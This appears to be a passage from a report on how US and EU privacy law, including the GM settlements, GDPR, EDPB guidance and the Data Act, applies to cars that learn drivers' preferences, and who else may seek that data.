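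The settlement with the states is stricter in some respects. According to Sheppard's *GM's $220 Million Multistate Privacy Settlement Follows FTC And California Actions* (2026), GM must warn drivers that sharing data for usage-based insurance may affect their rates or coverage. Customers who don't respond within ten days of an enrolment notice count as having declined OnStar. The settlement has no five-year ban on sales to consumer reporting agencies, so it would allow such sales with consent, though the FTC and California still forbid them.

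California's case is most relevant to correction histories. A maker that collects them to teach the car is not allowed to keep them in case they later become valuable for something else. The maker should delete each correction once it has been used to update the estimate and any period for checking has passed.

### European law

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs any use of personal data from a car. The ePrivacy Directive also covers connected cars, as it does computers and phones, so anyone who stores information in the car or reads information from it normally needs the user's consent first. Consent is not required for what is strictly necessary to provide an online service that the user has explicitly requested. Switching on a feature called "learn my preferences" may well count as such a request, which would cover the storage the feature needs. Uploading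 the driver's corrections to improve other people's cars is not necessary for that feature and would need separate consent.

In its summary for companies, *Connected vehicles & mobility data* (2026), the EDPB asks them to process data inside the car wherever possible. The maker may not tie consent to the purchase, and a buyer who refuses must still be able to drive the car. Location tracking should not run continuously by default, and passengers should see an icon when it is active.

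The strictest rule concerns traffic offences. Speed combined with location can reveal an offence, and the EDPB regards processing such data outside the car as generally forbidden, which is a serious obstacle to cloud training. A European maker that uploads drivers' many requests to exceed the limit, along with their positions, is compiling a record of speeding. The car should filter out these requests before uploading any data, which has no downside if the assistant ignores them anyway.

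The EU Data Act gives users the right to obtain the data their car generates and have them sent to another company. According to the European Commission's *Guidance on vehicle data, accompanying Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2025), this right covers raw signals, manual commands and settings chosen by the user, but not information that complex algorithms infer from them. Pedal presses and set-speed changes are therefore included, while driving scores and commands issued by adaptive cruise control are not.

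A learned preference could fall on either side. The guidance doesn't exclude a number just because it is an average, so a driver could probably claim the average of their own chosen gaps. A driver embedding is clearly an inference. The 1.34-second estimate in the earlier example is a weighted average, but it includes the maker's prior. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The GDPR's separate right of access also covers inferred personal data.

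The Data Act promotes access to data, while privacy rules favour keeping fewer of them. The Act exempts data that the car processes and deletes immediately, so that nobody can retrieve them. A car that learns privately therefore has little data to transfer when its owner wants to switch brands. An export button for the learned settings, in seconds and km/h, would solve this without keeping any recordings.

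Changes to these laws are under discussion. On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position that keeps the definition of personal data but clarifies when it covers data without names. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the same data could be personal for the company that collected them but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A supplier that receives driving recordings without names might claim to be such a recipient. That claim is weaker if the supplier also has named recordings of the same people, because driver fingerprinting could match the two sets.

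Another proposed change would give makers stronger grounds to refuse access if trade secrets could reach companies linked to countries with weak legal protection, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* explains. None of this is law yet. Talks with the European Parliament will begin only after Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

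### Who else may want the data

A learned time gap or braking point would help an insurer estimate crash risk. The EDPB accepts insurance based on driving style if customers can also choose an ordinary policy. It wants the car or an independent company to process the raw data where possible, and the insurer to receive only a final score. A carmaker should not calculate that score from the preference model, because drivers who know that a correction can raise their premium will stop correcting the car honestly.

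**Police.** GM doesn't need the driver's consent to answer a lawful government request, and other carmakers will also have to comply with court orders. Carmakers can only hand over data they have, so keeping the preference model in the car protects the driver from a broad search of the maker's servers, but not from a warrant for the car itself. Crash investigators need a record of which settings were active, but this can be a short file that the car overwrites on every trip unless it detects a crash.

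Drivers of company cars have less protection than private drivers. The FTC order excludes vehicles that businesses own or lease, and the EDPB's guidelines focus on private use. An employer could use the preference model to see which employees taught the car to follow closely, or where they park during working hours. Employees are hardly free to refuse consent to their employer, so the maker should keep personal preferences hidden from fleet managers.

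When partners share a car, an editable list of places could show each of them where the other has been, even if they have separate profiles. Each person's list should open only for that person. The car could recognise its drivers from how they drive, but the GDPR's definition of biometric data includes behaviour that identifies a person. For recognition by face, voice or fingerprint, the EDPB requires an alternative such as a PIN and wants the stored template to stay encrypted in the car. A cautious carmaker would apply the same safeguards to recognition by driving style.

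Unless a used car is wiped before sale, the buyer gets the seller's home address and braking preferences. The EDPB asks for a simple way to delete all personal data through the dashboard. The command should delete the numbers, places and embeddings the assistant has learned, the driver's contacts and navigation history, and any copies in the cloud. Hire cars should delete these data automatically after each customer.

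Deleting a driver's data doesn't easily remove what a shared model has already learned from it. If the maker has published only an average over 10,000 drivers, with noise added, one driver's value moved it by at most 0.0002 seconds, and nothing that identifies the driver remains. A network trained without such protection may have memorised particular trips, and the only sure way to remove them is to retrain it without that driver's data. Copies held by other companies are even harder to delete. GM must now ask the companies that received its data to delete it. Under the settlement with the states, GM may not resume sharing with a company until that company confirms the deletion in writing or names the law that prevents it.
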